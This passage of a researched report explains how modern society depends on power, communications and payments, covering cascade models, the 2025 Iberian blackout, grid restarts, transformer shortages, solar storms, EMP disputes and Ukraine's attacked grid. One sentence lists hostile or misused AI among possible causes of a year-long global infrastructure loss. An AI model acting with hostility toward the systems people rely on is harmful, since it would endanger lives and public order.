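# How far modern society depends on electronic infrastructure, and who could live without it

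## What depends on electricity and computers, and the kinds of loss

People in industrial countries get their food, water, fuel, money and medical care through systems that run on electricity, computers and communications. Planners call these systems critical infrastructure. The term covers power, water, fuel, food supply, communications, payments, transport and health care, because a failure in any of them quickly endangers life or public order. A kitchen tap, for example, depends on electric pumps, a treatment plant, regular deliveries of chemicals and a control room. Lawmakers define the term by the service and leave the type of equipment open. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities counts any asset, network or system "necessary for the provision of an essential service". Germany put the directive into national law in March 2026. The Bundesgesetzblatt's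 *KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (2026) covers ten sectors, including space and household waste, and usually classes an installation as critical if it serves at least 500,000 people.

Computers do much of the switching in these systems. An industrial control system is a set of computers that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and refrigeration. For example, it starts the pump that refills a water tower when the level drops at breakfast time. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small, rugged computer that directly operates a single machine; an automatic car wash typically has one. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups industrial control systems with building automation and transport systems as "operational technology", and notes that all critical infrastructures contain it. A PLC fault can stop a pump or burst a pipe, rather than just spoiling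 data as an office computer fault does.

Computers also handle the ordering of stock. A business using just-in-time supply holds little stock and relies on frequent deliveries. A supermarket till records each loaf sold, and the computer system orders the next day's bread that evening. This saves storage and waste, but the shop has very little stock if the orders or the lorries stop.

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each part that stops overloads the next or cuts off its supply. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes one in Texas during the winter storm of February 2021, when gas production failed, then gas-fired power stations, then the wider grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry. In a common-mode failure, by contrast, many separate systems fail at the same moment because a component they share has failed,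 as when two alarm clocks stop because the socket powering both goes dead.

On 3 January 2026, an arson attack on a cable bridge cut off power to part of southwest Berlin. Almost 50,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses lost power, according to the Green members of parliament who later questioned the federal government, and full supply returned only on the fifth day. Grid engineers work to the "n−1" criterion, which requires the network to keep running after the loss of any single component. In its reply to the Greens, *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026), the government confirmed that the network had met this criterion because it had parallel cables. However, those cables crossed the same bridge, so one attack could disable them together.

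### Three losses that people confuse

In a digital outage, computer services fail while the power stays on, so card payments, bookings and deliveries may stop even though lights and refrigerators still work. The cause can be a faulty software update, a breakdown at a cloud provider, a cyberattack or the loss of a satellite. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite. A digital outage can become a physical one if it reaches industrial control systems.

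In a regional blackout, an area loses electricity for days or weeks. A prolonged blackout here means one that covers a large region and lasts two weeks or more. *What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a study for the German parliament, lists technical and human failure, crime, terrorism, epidemics and extreme weather as causes. According to the study, a blackout this long and widespread would probably require the physical destruction of hard-to-replace parts, such as turbine sets or large transformers, at several sites.

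The third case is a global catastrophic infrastructure loss (GCIL), in which the world loses electricity, and with it most industry, for a year or more. Possible causes include an extreme solar storm, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded at high altitude, coordinated cyberattacks, a pandemic that keeps essential workers at home, and hostile or misused AI. No such event has happened, so all figures for it come from models or judgement.

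In practice, these losses differ in how much still works nearby. During a digital outage, staff can often fall back on paper and cash. A blacked-out region can receive generators, diesel and food from its neighbours. In a GCIL, the neighbouring regions have no power either, and nor do the factories that would build replacement transformers.

### Four ways to depend on something

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly drew up the classification that planners still use. Petit and Lewis (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory, take from it a basic distinction between a dependency, which runs one way, and an interdependency, which runs both ways. The original text, in passages reprinted by Penn State World Campus, sets out four classes.

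- **Physical:** one system needs the material output of another. A railway carries coal to a power station, and the power station supplies the railway.
- **Cyber:** a system needs information that arrives over a network. Grid operators and railway dispatchers both rely on remote computerised control.
- **Geographic:** systems sit close enough together for one local event to damage them all. The example in the paper is an electrical line and a fibre-optic cable slung under a bridge.
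- **Logical:** the link runs through human decisions, prices or rules. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads, and the roads clog.

The classes overlap, and a single waterworks may well have all four. The scheme is qualitative and can't predict anything by itself, but it is useful for matching remedies to weaknesses. For example, a spare cable protects against a physical fault in the first cable, but not against a geographic one if both cables lie on the same bridge.

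### Sudden collapse, in theory and in real grids

Physicists have addressed the harder question of whether interdependence makes a whole society fragile. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node depends on one node in the other network. The researchers remove some nodes at random. Any remaining nodes cut off from the main body of their own network stop working, and so do the nodes that depend on them in the other network. Those losses cut off more nodes, and the failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

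For networks with links placed at random, the outcome reduces to a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. Then:

- single network: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))
- two coupled networks: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The bracket is the chance that a node still connects to the main body. A coupled node must be connected in both networks, so the bracket is squared. In the single network, S can shrink smoothly to zero as the damage grows, but in the coupled pair the right-hand side falls off as S² when S is small, faster than the left. A small working core therefore cannot sustain itself, and the pair keeps either a substantial core or none.

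With four links per node, a single network keeps a main body until it loses 75 per cent of its nodes, while the coupled pair fails at about 39 per cent. Just before that point about 31 per cent of the nodes still work, and just after it essentially none do. Heavily connected hubs protect a single network against random damage, but they make a coupled pair more vulnerable because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also reports that isolated networks fail gradually and interdependent ones fail abruptly.

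The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that a node fails as soon as its partner does and that links between networks only spread failures. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested both assumptions on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They let electricity redistribute itself according to a simplified version of the physical laws, and they used the communication network to report overloaded lines and carry orders to cut supply or demand before the overload spread. They disabled 5 per cent of the nodes and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link.

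More coupling made the grid sturdier in two of the three versions, one where the communication nodes had reliable batteries and one where they failed in proportion to the power lost locally. Coupling did harm only in the third, where a power node shut down immediately when it lost its communication partner, an arrangement that engineers try to avoid. Even without any coupling, however, the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in the physical model than in a simple model where failure spreads only between neighbours, because an overload can trip a line hundreds of miles away.

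So abrupt collapse is possible in badly designed systems, but it is not a general property of connected ones. However, Korkali and colleagues assumed that damage was random and control commands were well chosen. They acknowledge that automation also lets a cyberattack reach more components, but their experiments do not include an intruder who sends the commands.

Real systems also have people who set priorities and find substitutes. A power outage in Berlin lasted 104 hours, the longest since 1945 (Wieland 2026, *Großflächige Stromausfälle im Kontext von Hitzeereignissen*). According to BAKS (2026), Germany's federal academy for security policy, hospitals switched to emergency power. Care homes had to wait for mobile generators, and army tankers brought fuel for some of the generators. Mobile reception was very poor at first, and several train lines stopped for a time because the signal boxes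 had no electricity. The city coped, but only part of it had lost power.

### A simple rule for when a service stops

Batteries, tanks and stocks buy time, and a simple rule shows how much. It is an illustration and not a forecasting tool. A service stops at the earliest moment at which any essential input has failed and the stock that covers for it has run out:

T(i) = min over j of [T(j) + B(i,j)]

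Here T(i) is the time at which service i stops, j runs over everything that i needs, and the backup time B(i,j) is how long i can work without j. The table applies the rule to five services, using invented round figures. A site with a generator can do without the grid but needs diesel, so its tank counts as backup against the loss of the fuel depot. In this example, the depot can fill tankers by gravity.

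| Service | Essential inputs and backup time | Calculation | Stops at hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Initial failure | – | 0 |
| Phone mast | Grid: 2-hour battery | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| Fuel depot | Phone network: 12 hours of orders in hand | 2 + 12 | 14 |
| Waterworks | Fuel: 48-hour tank; phone network: 72 hours of manual operation | lower of 14 + 48 and 2 + 72 | 62 |
| Hospital | Fuel: 72-hour tank; water: 12-hour tank | lower of 14 + 72 and 62 + 12 | 74 |

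The hospital closes because it runs out of water, with 12 hours of diesel left, so a bigger fuel tank would not keep it open longer. A 24-hour battery at the phone mast would keep the depot, the waterworks and the hospital all running for another 22 hours. Mathematically, this is a shortest-path problem. The failure reaches each service by the quickest route, so only delays along that route keep the service running longer.

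The rule treats a service as either on or off, but a waterworks may go on supplying the lower parts of a town after its pumps stop. It leaves out rationing, which stretches a stock, and repair, which can end the failure before the stock runs out. It also assumes that every input is indispensable, although a hospital without mains water may get a delivery by truck. For these reasons, the rule overstates the loss. It can also understate it, because generators sometimes fail to start and frightened people use more of whatever is left. Petermann and colleagues expect most mobile base stations to become overloaded within minutes, before their batteries run out.

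### The German parliament's blackout study

Getting realistic values for B requires asking the people who run the sites. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, which advises the country's parliament, made a broad attempt to do this, and Petermann and colleagues wrote up the results. They assumed a blackout lasting at least two weeks across several German states, and followed its effects on communications, transport, water, food, health care, finance and prisons. They gave simultaneous fires in the transformers of several power stations as a plausible cause.

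The researchers commissioned reports from consultancies, questioned companies and authorities, and met experts from each sector, some of whom refused to answer. They used this material to build a plausible course of events, hour by hour at first and then day by day, but did not simulate the interactions between sectors. Most of the sector accounts stop after eight to ten days because the researchers judged that the situation would already be catastrophic by then, so the two-week scenario has little detail on its second week. They describe the work as a pilot study and warn of major uncertainties in some of the results.

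The study's boldest conclusion is that it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole". This is expert opinion that no past outage could confirm, because nobody knows how a city behaves in its second week without power. Among the major blackouts the study lists, the longest, in the Münsterland region in 2005, lasted up to seven days and affected some 250,000 people. The largest, in Italy in 2003, affected 57 million people but ended within 18 hours. The study is stronger on backup times, because engineers know how long batteries last.

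However, these figures describe Germany around 2010, before landline telephones moved to the internet and when wind and solar power had a much smaller share of the grid. Newer equipment is not always more resilient. The analogue relay stations for police and fire-service radio could run for four to eight hours on emergency power, but the designers of the digital network that was about to replace them specified batteries that would last two hours.

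## How power grids fail and how they are restarted

Batteries and fuel tanks have to last until the grid comes back, which can take from an hour to many months. Most blackouts leave the generators, lines and transformers undamaged, and engineers restart the grid within a day or so. A blackout is likely to last much longer if whatever caused it also destroyed more equipment than crews can quickly replace.

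### Why supply and demand must match every second

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so when millions of people put the kettle on, generators have to deliver the extra power immediately. Conventional power stations have heavy rotors that all turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency drops.

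How fast it drops depends on the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could meet the grid's full output. This energy grows with the square of the speed, so slowing the rotors by 1 per cent releases about 2 per cent of it. That is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the initial rate of fall:

df/dt = f0 · ΔP / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost generation as a share of the total. On a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing 5 per cent of generation makes the frequency fall by 50 × 0.05 / (2 × 4), or about 0.3 Hz a second. With half the inertia, it would fall twice as fast. Wind and solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that usually contribute little inertia.

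Falling at 0.3 Hz a second, the frequency would drop from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in a little over three seconds. It normally stops falling well before that, because power stations automatically open their steam or water valves further and batteries feed in power. If it does reach 49 Hz, European grids begin load shedding, in which relays disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the system.

Relays also disconnect lines, transformers and generators when current, frequency or voltage strays outside safe limits. This protects the equipment, but whatever is still connected has to carry the extra load. In August 2003, overgrown trees touched transmission lines in Ohio, and the disconnections that followed left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Most had power again within two days because the equipment had survived.

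### Too much voltage

A grid with plenty of generation can also fail if its voltage rises too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Coils, such as those in motors, absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage.

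A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies depends on its voltage, which hardly changes, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore absorbs more than it supplies, which lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded line raises it.

Operators have to correct the voltage close to where the problem arises. In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, the power engineer Janusz Bialek (2026) approximates the flow of reactive power along a line as Q = Vr(Vs − Vr)/X, where Vs and Vr are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends and X is the reactance. Because X grows with the line's length, sending much reactive power a long way would need a larger difference in voltage than the grid can tolerate.

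### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Excess voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on a mild spring day, cutting power to about 55 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe.

Around midday, wind and solar plants were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, much of it in the southwest. Only ten conventional power stations were supporting the voltage, and few of them were there. Another was supposed to help but did not connect in time, according to Bialek.

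At 12:03 the voltage and frequency began to oscillate, which investigators later traced to the inverter controls of a renewable plant. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, with generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe. Operators damped both within minutes by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. These measures also raised the voltage, partly because each line carried a lighter load with more lines in service and less power flowing.

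The voltage was still within Spain's limits at 12:32, when the final sequence began.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants began to reduce output, by about 500 megawatts (MW) in total; small plants dropped out and the voltage rose |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, with the loss of 727 MW |
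| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stopped and the whole system was dead |

The collapse took 84 seconds, and only the last 27 came after the Granada transformer disconnected. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Load shedding raised the voltage further because it cut off customers whose equipment also absorbed reactive power. Even so, Bialek reports that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

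Spain had several ways to hold the voltage down, but none worked fast enough. Its rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, several large conventional generators met their reactive-power target less than 75 per cent of the time and faced no penalty. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was connected.

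Some plants also disconnected too early. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the voltage on the high-voltage side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435.

Bialek attributes the collapse, which many people blamed on renewable energy, to Spain adding wind and solar plants without adapting how it ran the grid. Portugal is good evidence for this, because renewable plants above 1 MW do help to control voltage there, and no plant in the country disconnected until the Spanish cascade was almost complete. Low inertia was not the cause either. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that inertia was above the recommended 2 seconds before the collapse, and the panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

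The specific faults are fairly cheap to fix, and Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. But while engineers understand a single inverter well, they don't yet understand how thousands of them behave together, and Bialek expects more blackouts on grids in general while they learn.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start. A coal plant has to run pumps, fans and coal mills before it generates anything, and a nuclear plant normally needs a dependable outside supply before it can restart. A black start therefore begins with the few plants that can start without outside power. These are mainly hydroelectric plants, where a battery or a small diesel generator can open the water gates, and some gas turbines that have their own starting engines. Suitably equipped large batteries can also begin a black start.

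Operators then build small "islands" around these plants. They connect a line, then a district, then another power station, and keep supply and demand balanced at each step. Small islands are easily disturbed. If an island has 200 MW of generation and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, connecting a 10 MW district creates a 5 per cent shortfall, and the frequency starts to fall at 0.3 Hz a second, as in the earlier example. Connecting a line that carries no load raises the voltage. A district that has been without power for hours also draws more than usual, because all its refrigerators and heaters start together.

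Once two islands are stable, operators match their frequency, voltage and timing and join them. The combined island can absorb bigger disturbances. Rooftop solar panels can upset the balance between supply and demand by reconnecting on their own.

Spain could also draw power from its neighbours. France restored power to a substation at Hernani, near the border, at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, and power from Morocco followed at 13:04. This mattered because several of Spain's own attempts to restart the grid failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from adjoining areas.

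Portugal had to restart its grid without outside power because its only neighbour, Spain, was also blacked out. According to ENTSO-E (2025), Portugal's two black-start plants started successfully at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. Operators reconnected the first line from Spain at 18:36 and finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22. Spain's transmission grid was restored at about 04:00, and by 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand. Portugal therefore went more than three and a half hours without a working black-start plant, even though its equipment was undamaged. After a continental blackout, most countries would also have to restart without power from their neighbours.

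Restarting a grid also requires control rooms to agree each step with power stations and local network companies. In April 2025, some of those companies lost their voice links, although the national operators kept theirs. The expert panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup for voice and data links that do not use the public networks, and a realistic test of black-start plants every three years.

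Crews need fuel to drive to substations that no longer respond to remote commands. The switches there run on batteries, and when these are flat, someone has to bring a generator and diesel. Each failed attempt to restart the grid can drain the batteries further and make the next attempt harder.

### What turns hours into months

Large power transformers are the hardest parts of a grid to replace. They raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it near customers. The biggest weigh several hundred tonnes and travel on special rail wagons or road transporters. Manufacturers typically build each one to order, so a spare from one site may not suit another.

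Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that US waiting times for transformers rose from about six months to more than two years within four years. In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, cited in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found waits of up to four years for large units.

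Some of the reported transformer shortage may reflect how utilities buy. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker quoted by Power Magazine, denies that there is a shortage and offers delivery 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. Tarver has an interest in saying so, but utilities do have strict rules about which suppliers they may use.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect the supply of transformers to tighten further. If demand stays high, they project a US shortfall of almost 15 per cent over the next four years, or about 25 per cent if trade is also disrupted. Only one US mill makes the special steel for the cores of large transformers, according to Tuddenham.

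These figures don't reliably predict how long replacement would take after a disaster. Much of the wait is time in a queue, and a government could move a blacked-out city to the front. Utilities could also share spares or take transformers from less important sites. These measures would work if five or ten transformers were lost. If several hundred were lost, replacement would be limited by how many transformers factories could make, and in a GCIL they would make none.

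### Solar storms

A solar storm could damage transformers across a wide area at once. The sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which disturbs the Earth's magnetic field when it arrives. The changing field drives slowly varying currents through the ground, and these enter long power lines through the earth connections of transformers.

Transformers are built for alternating current, and the slow current behaves almost like direct current. It magnetises the iron core until it saturates during part of each cycle. The transformer then heats up, absorbs a lot of reactive power and distorts the current. The loss of reactive power can make the voltage collapse, and the distortion can make protective relays disconnect healthy equipment.

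On 13 March 1989, a geomagnetic storm blacked out Quebec by causing healthy equipment to disconnect. Distorted currents tripped the seven devices that held up the voltage on the long lines from the northern hydroelectric plants, and the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost power. After nine hours, Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, had restored 83 per cent of supply. The storm did permanent damage in only a few places, including the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, where it damaged a transformer. Salem's owner found a spare from a cancelled nuclear project and had it working within about six weeks, much sooner than a new one could have arrived.

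The geomagnetic storm of 10–11 May 2024 was the strongest in two decades, but it caused no major blackout, though New Zealand's grid operator switched off some lines as a precaution. The lack of a major blackout is encouraging, but the storm was only about 70 per cent as strong as the 1989 storm on the usual magnetic index, and most estimates put the Carrington storm of 1859 well above both.

Engineers disagree about what a storm of that size would do. John Kappenman, a consultant whose estimates appeared in a 2008 report by the US National Academies, calculated that an extreme storm could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk and leave 130 million people without power. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, concluded in 2012 that voltage collapse was the more likely result. What happened in Quebec and at Salem fits NERC's conclusion better,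 but the magnetic field in that storm changed about a tenth as fast as in the one Kappenman modelled.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would send out an electromagnetic pulse in three stages. The first, E1, rises within billionths of a second to as much as 50,000 volts per metre and can destroy electronics. E2 resembles a nearby lightning strike. E3 lasts from a second to several minutes and affects transformers much as a severe solar storm does (Horton, 2019, *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*). An explosion 200 kilometres up could affect an area of about 3 million square miles, roughly the size of the contiguous United States, although the pulse weakens with distance.

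The US Congress created the EMP Commission in 2001 to study this threat, and the commission warned of blackouts lasting a year or longer. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2017) disagreed. It modelled E3 from a single weapon and estimated that only 3 to 14 large transformers would be at risk of heat damage, depending on the target.

In April 2019 EPRI published the results of a three-year project that also covered the combined effect of the early and late stages. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that a regional blackout was possible, that damage to large transformers would be "minimal", and that recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts. That recovery time assumes that utilities have already protected their electronics against E1.

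Members of the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists, sided with the Commission in *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). They objected mainly to EPRI's estimate of the strength of E3. The Commission had derived a peak of 85 volts per kilometre from Soviet nuclear tests over Kazakhstan, while EPRI used a Los Alamos National Laboratory model that gave about 35. Ground currents rise in proportion to the field, so the stronger field would drive about 2.4 times as much current through each transformer.

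The two sides also disagreed about relays. The Commission's tests found faults and damage at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI's found them at 15,000 to 80,000. EPRI estimated that E1 would damage or disrupt relays at about 5 per cent of line terminals, or 15 per cent with a stronger pulse, and considered this a moderate problem. The task force pointed out that the 2003 blackout had started with trees touching lines, and objected that EPRI had assumed only one weapon.

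Neither side is impartial, since utilities fund EPRI and would have to pay for protection, and the task force relied heavily on the Commission's work. The critics' best point is that the research was too narrow in scope, which EPRI largely concedes. Randy Horton, who led the research, acknowledged in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that the team had looked only at the transmission system and that a pulse "would hit everything".

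The number of transformers lost may therefore matter less than the condition of control systems in power stations, which EPRI had not yet tested. There is little direct evidence, and it is old. The American Starfish Prime test of 1962 put out 36 strings of street lights in Hawaii, 900 miles away, but the grid of that time had hardly any digital electronics.

### Ukraine's grid under attack

Engineers in Ukraine have restored power even as Russia has kept destroying the grid's equipment. Russia's systematic missile and drone attacks began in October 2022. On 23 November an attack disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear power stations and blacked out much of the country, but engineers reconnected them all within two days.

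In September 2024, the IEA estimated that about half of Ukraine's generating capacity was occupied, destroyed or damaged during the first winter of attacks. It also estimated that missiles and drones had damaged about half of the country's large substations that winter. The attacks of spring 2024 disabled several more gigawatts of capacity. The agency warned that supply could fall short of peak winter demand by as much as a third.

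Ukrainian engineers kept the grid going by repairing it constantly and rationing power. They cut off districts in turn, on published timetables, so that hospitals and waterworks got priority. They surrounded transformers with sandbags and stone-filled cages to stop fragments, and built concrete shelters over some. European utilities sent spare transformers, and companies installed small gas generators and large batteries, which are harder to knock out than one big power station. Ukraine had also connected its grid to the rest of Europe's three weeks after the invasion, so it could import power.

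Russia adapted too, and the winter of 2025–26 was among the hardest of the war. After an attack on 9 January 2026, about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv lost heating in freezing weather, and the government declared an energy emergency that month. On 31 January, the failure of two high-voltage lines caused cascading outages that reached Kyiv and Moldova. Crews restored most of the supply within about a day.

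So heavy physical damage need not cause a total blackout lasting months. A damaged grid can still meet part of the demand for part of the day, which is much better than no power for a water pump or a hospital. But Ukraine had neighbours with working grids, foreign money and a stream of donated equipment. It also kept most of its nuclear generation, because Russia mostly attacked the substations around the plants rather than the reactors.

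### How likely is a long blackout?

Wealthy countries have had blackouts lasting weeks. The ice storm of January 1998 brought down so many pylons and poles in southern Quebec that some households waited about five weeks for power. In September 2017, Hurricane Maria cut power to almost all of Puerto Rico. A month later about four-fifths of customers still had no power, and crews needed about 11 months to reconnect the last of them. In both cases the main damage was to lines and poles, and help came from outside the affected areas. On this record, another such blackout somewhere in the next decade or two is more likely than not.

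There is no record of a year-long blackout across a continent, so researchers can only estimate how often a possible cause might occur and how much equipment it would destroy. In 2012, Pete Riley extrapolated from the frequency of smaller solar storms and estimated a chance of about 12 per cent per decade for one as strong as Carrington. In 2019, David Moriña and colleagues used a different statistical method and estimated between 0.46 and 1.88 per cent per decade. Such a wide gap is unsurprising with so few extreme storms on record.

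The chance of a year-long blackout must be lower than the chance of the storm. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated in 2013 that a Carrington-sized storm would leave 20 to 40 million North Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. Even that would be a regional disaster, and most of the continent could still send help. The danger also varies widely with latitude, local rock and grid design, so a single storm is even less likely to cut power worldwide.

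The probability of a deliberate attack is harder to estimate, because it depends on what governments or other attackers decide to do. Any annual probability for a nuclear pulse, or for a cyberattack on many grids at once, is a judgement about motive and capability. Physical evidence can only help estimate how much damage an attack would do.

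## Communications, satellite timing and payments

After the April 2025 blackout, engineers needed more than 15 hours to restore Spain's transmission grid, but most mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours. Phones therefore tend to lose signal while the grid is still restarting, and card payments stop even sooner. Both services can also fail while the power stays on, because thousands of organisations share the same software, cloud providers and satellite time signals.

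### What a phone call and a card payment need

A mobile phone sends a radio signal to a base station, usually on a nearby mast. The mast passes the signal by cable or microwave link to a switching centre, where computers check the caller's SIM card against a database and find the mast closest to the person being called. Masts also need very accurate time, which they usually get from navigation satellites.

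Landline calls now mostly travel as internet data, from a router in the home to a local exchange and then to a trunk exchange that links regions.

A card payment uses the same networks and involves more organisations. The shop's terminal reads the chip and sends an encrypted request to a payment processor. A card network such as Visa forwards the request to the bank that issued the card, whose data centre checks the balance and approves the payment. The reply comes back the same way, normally within seconds. The banks settle with each other later, through accounts at the central bank.

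Petermann and colleagues collected backup times for most of this equipment in Germany around 2010.

| Equipment | Backup time without mains power |
|---|---|
| Mobile handset | A few days, if charged and used moderately |
| Home router or cordless phone | None |
| Mobile mast | 15 minutes to 8 hours, often about 2 hours |
| Local telephone exchange | 15 minutes to 8 hours, but up to 48 hours in some large cities |
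| Mobile switching centre | 8 to 48 hours, or about 4 days on another estimate |
| Large bank's data centre | About a week on diesel |
| Shop till and most cash machines | None, unless the building has a generator |

Operators give the best protection to the equipment that serves the most customers. This works well when a power cut hits one district, but in a regional blackout the masts and local exchanges fail first, cutting customers off even though the switching centres still work. Similarly, a large bank could remain able to approve card payments for a week after shops lost the means to request them.

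The German study concluded that the public would lose most telephone and internet services within hours, and the rest within days. Battery-powered and car radios would last longest, possibly for weeks, because public broadcasters have emergency studios and generators and the receivers use little power. Amateur radio and satellite phones would also keep working, but could carry only a tiny share of normal traffic.

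Past blackouts support this for the first few days. In a survey of 592 residents after the 2005 Münsterland blackout, 88 per cent had been unable to use their landline and 73 per cent their mobile phone. In Ontario's 2003 blackout, landlines mostly kept working and mobile service was back to normal by the fourth day, but some companies had brought in generators from outside the province. Radio was probably the most important source of news on the first night.

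### Changes since 2011

The end of copper telephone lines has made landlines less resilient. A copper line carried a little power from the exchange, so a simple corded phone kept working during a power cut until the exchange's batteries ran out. About half of Germany's 39 million landlines were still analogue in 2009. Deutsche Telekom has since moved its customers to internet telephony, and BT plans to close Britain's analogue network at the end of January 2027. Ofcom, the British regulator, expects phone companies to give customers who depend on a landline a way to make emergency calls for at least an hour in a power cut.

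Many fibre networks have no powered equipment between the exchange and the home, so a household that runs its router from a battery can stay online as long as the exchange does. In Ukraine, 53 per cent of internet customers have this kind of connection, according to InternetUA's *Зв’язок понад 10 годин без світла* (2026).

Governments have also begun to set minimum backup times for masts. Ukraine's three largest operators must already keep mobile service running for more than 10 hours in a blackout. The government now wants at least 70 per cent of base stations to run for 72 hours without the grid, and aims to reach this in 2026–27, as ForUA's *Уряд посилює вимоги до мобільних операторів на випадок блекаутів* (2026) reports. California has required 72 hours of backup since 2020 in areas with a high risk of wildfire.

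Spain's planned rules are much weaker. Holt (2026) reported in June, in *Spain will require carriers to keep mobile networks live during power outages*, that operators will have to provide at least four hours of service. The decree must be approved by the end of 2026 and will be rolled out over three years, according to Begeek's *Les opérateurs espagnols contraints de maintenir le réseau sans électricité* (2026). Four hours is about a quarter of the time engineers needed to restore the transmission grid in 2025. Denmark announced on 19 November 2026 that it would require more backup power, but gave no minimum number of hours (Teige, *Will Denmark's Phones Stay On?*, 2026).

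Germany's Federal Network Agency has proposed a "crisis core network" that would use existing infrastructure to preserve voice calls, emergency calls and other basic mobile services (Daws, 2026, *Germany proposes crisis core network for mobile service*). The network would help if a fault or an attack disabled an operator's central computers, but it would do little for customers whose nearest mast had run out of battery power.

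Satellite communication has improved the most. In 2011 a satellite phone was an expensive specialist device. Some ordinary phones have been able to send emergency texts by satellite since 2022, and Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX, serves millions of customers. A standard Starlink dish uses roughly 75 watts, so a 1 kilowatt-hour battery runs it for about 13 hours. The satellites can pass data to one another by laser and send it down to a ground station outside the area of a blackout.

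A village could share one satellite dish, but a city could not move all its traffic to satellites, because everyone in a wide area shares the capacity of the few satellites overhead. A whole satellite network can also fail at once, as on 24 July 2025, when a fault in Starlink's internal software cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours.

### Satellite navigation as a clock

Navigation satellites, such as the American GPS satellites, carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. Its cheap clock is slightly wrong, so it must solve for four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), which requires four satellites. The solution therefore gives accurate time as well as position. A receiver that never moves, such as one on a phone mast, can get the time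 from a single satellite.

Most 5G networks need precise timing because masts and handsets take turns to transmit on the same frequency. If one mast's clock drifts, the mast transmits while its neighbour is receiving. Each mast therefore has to stay within about 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the correct time.

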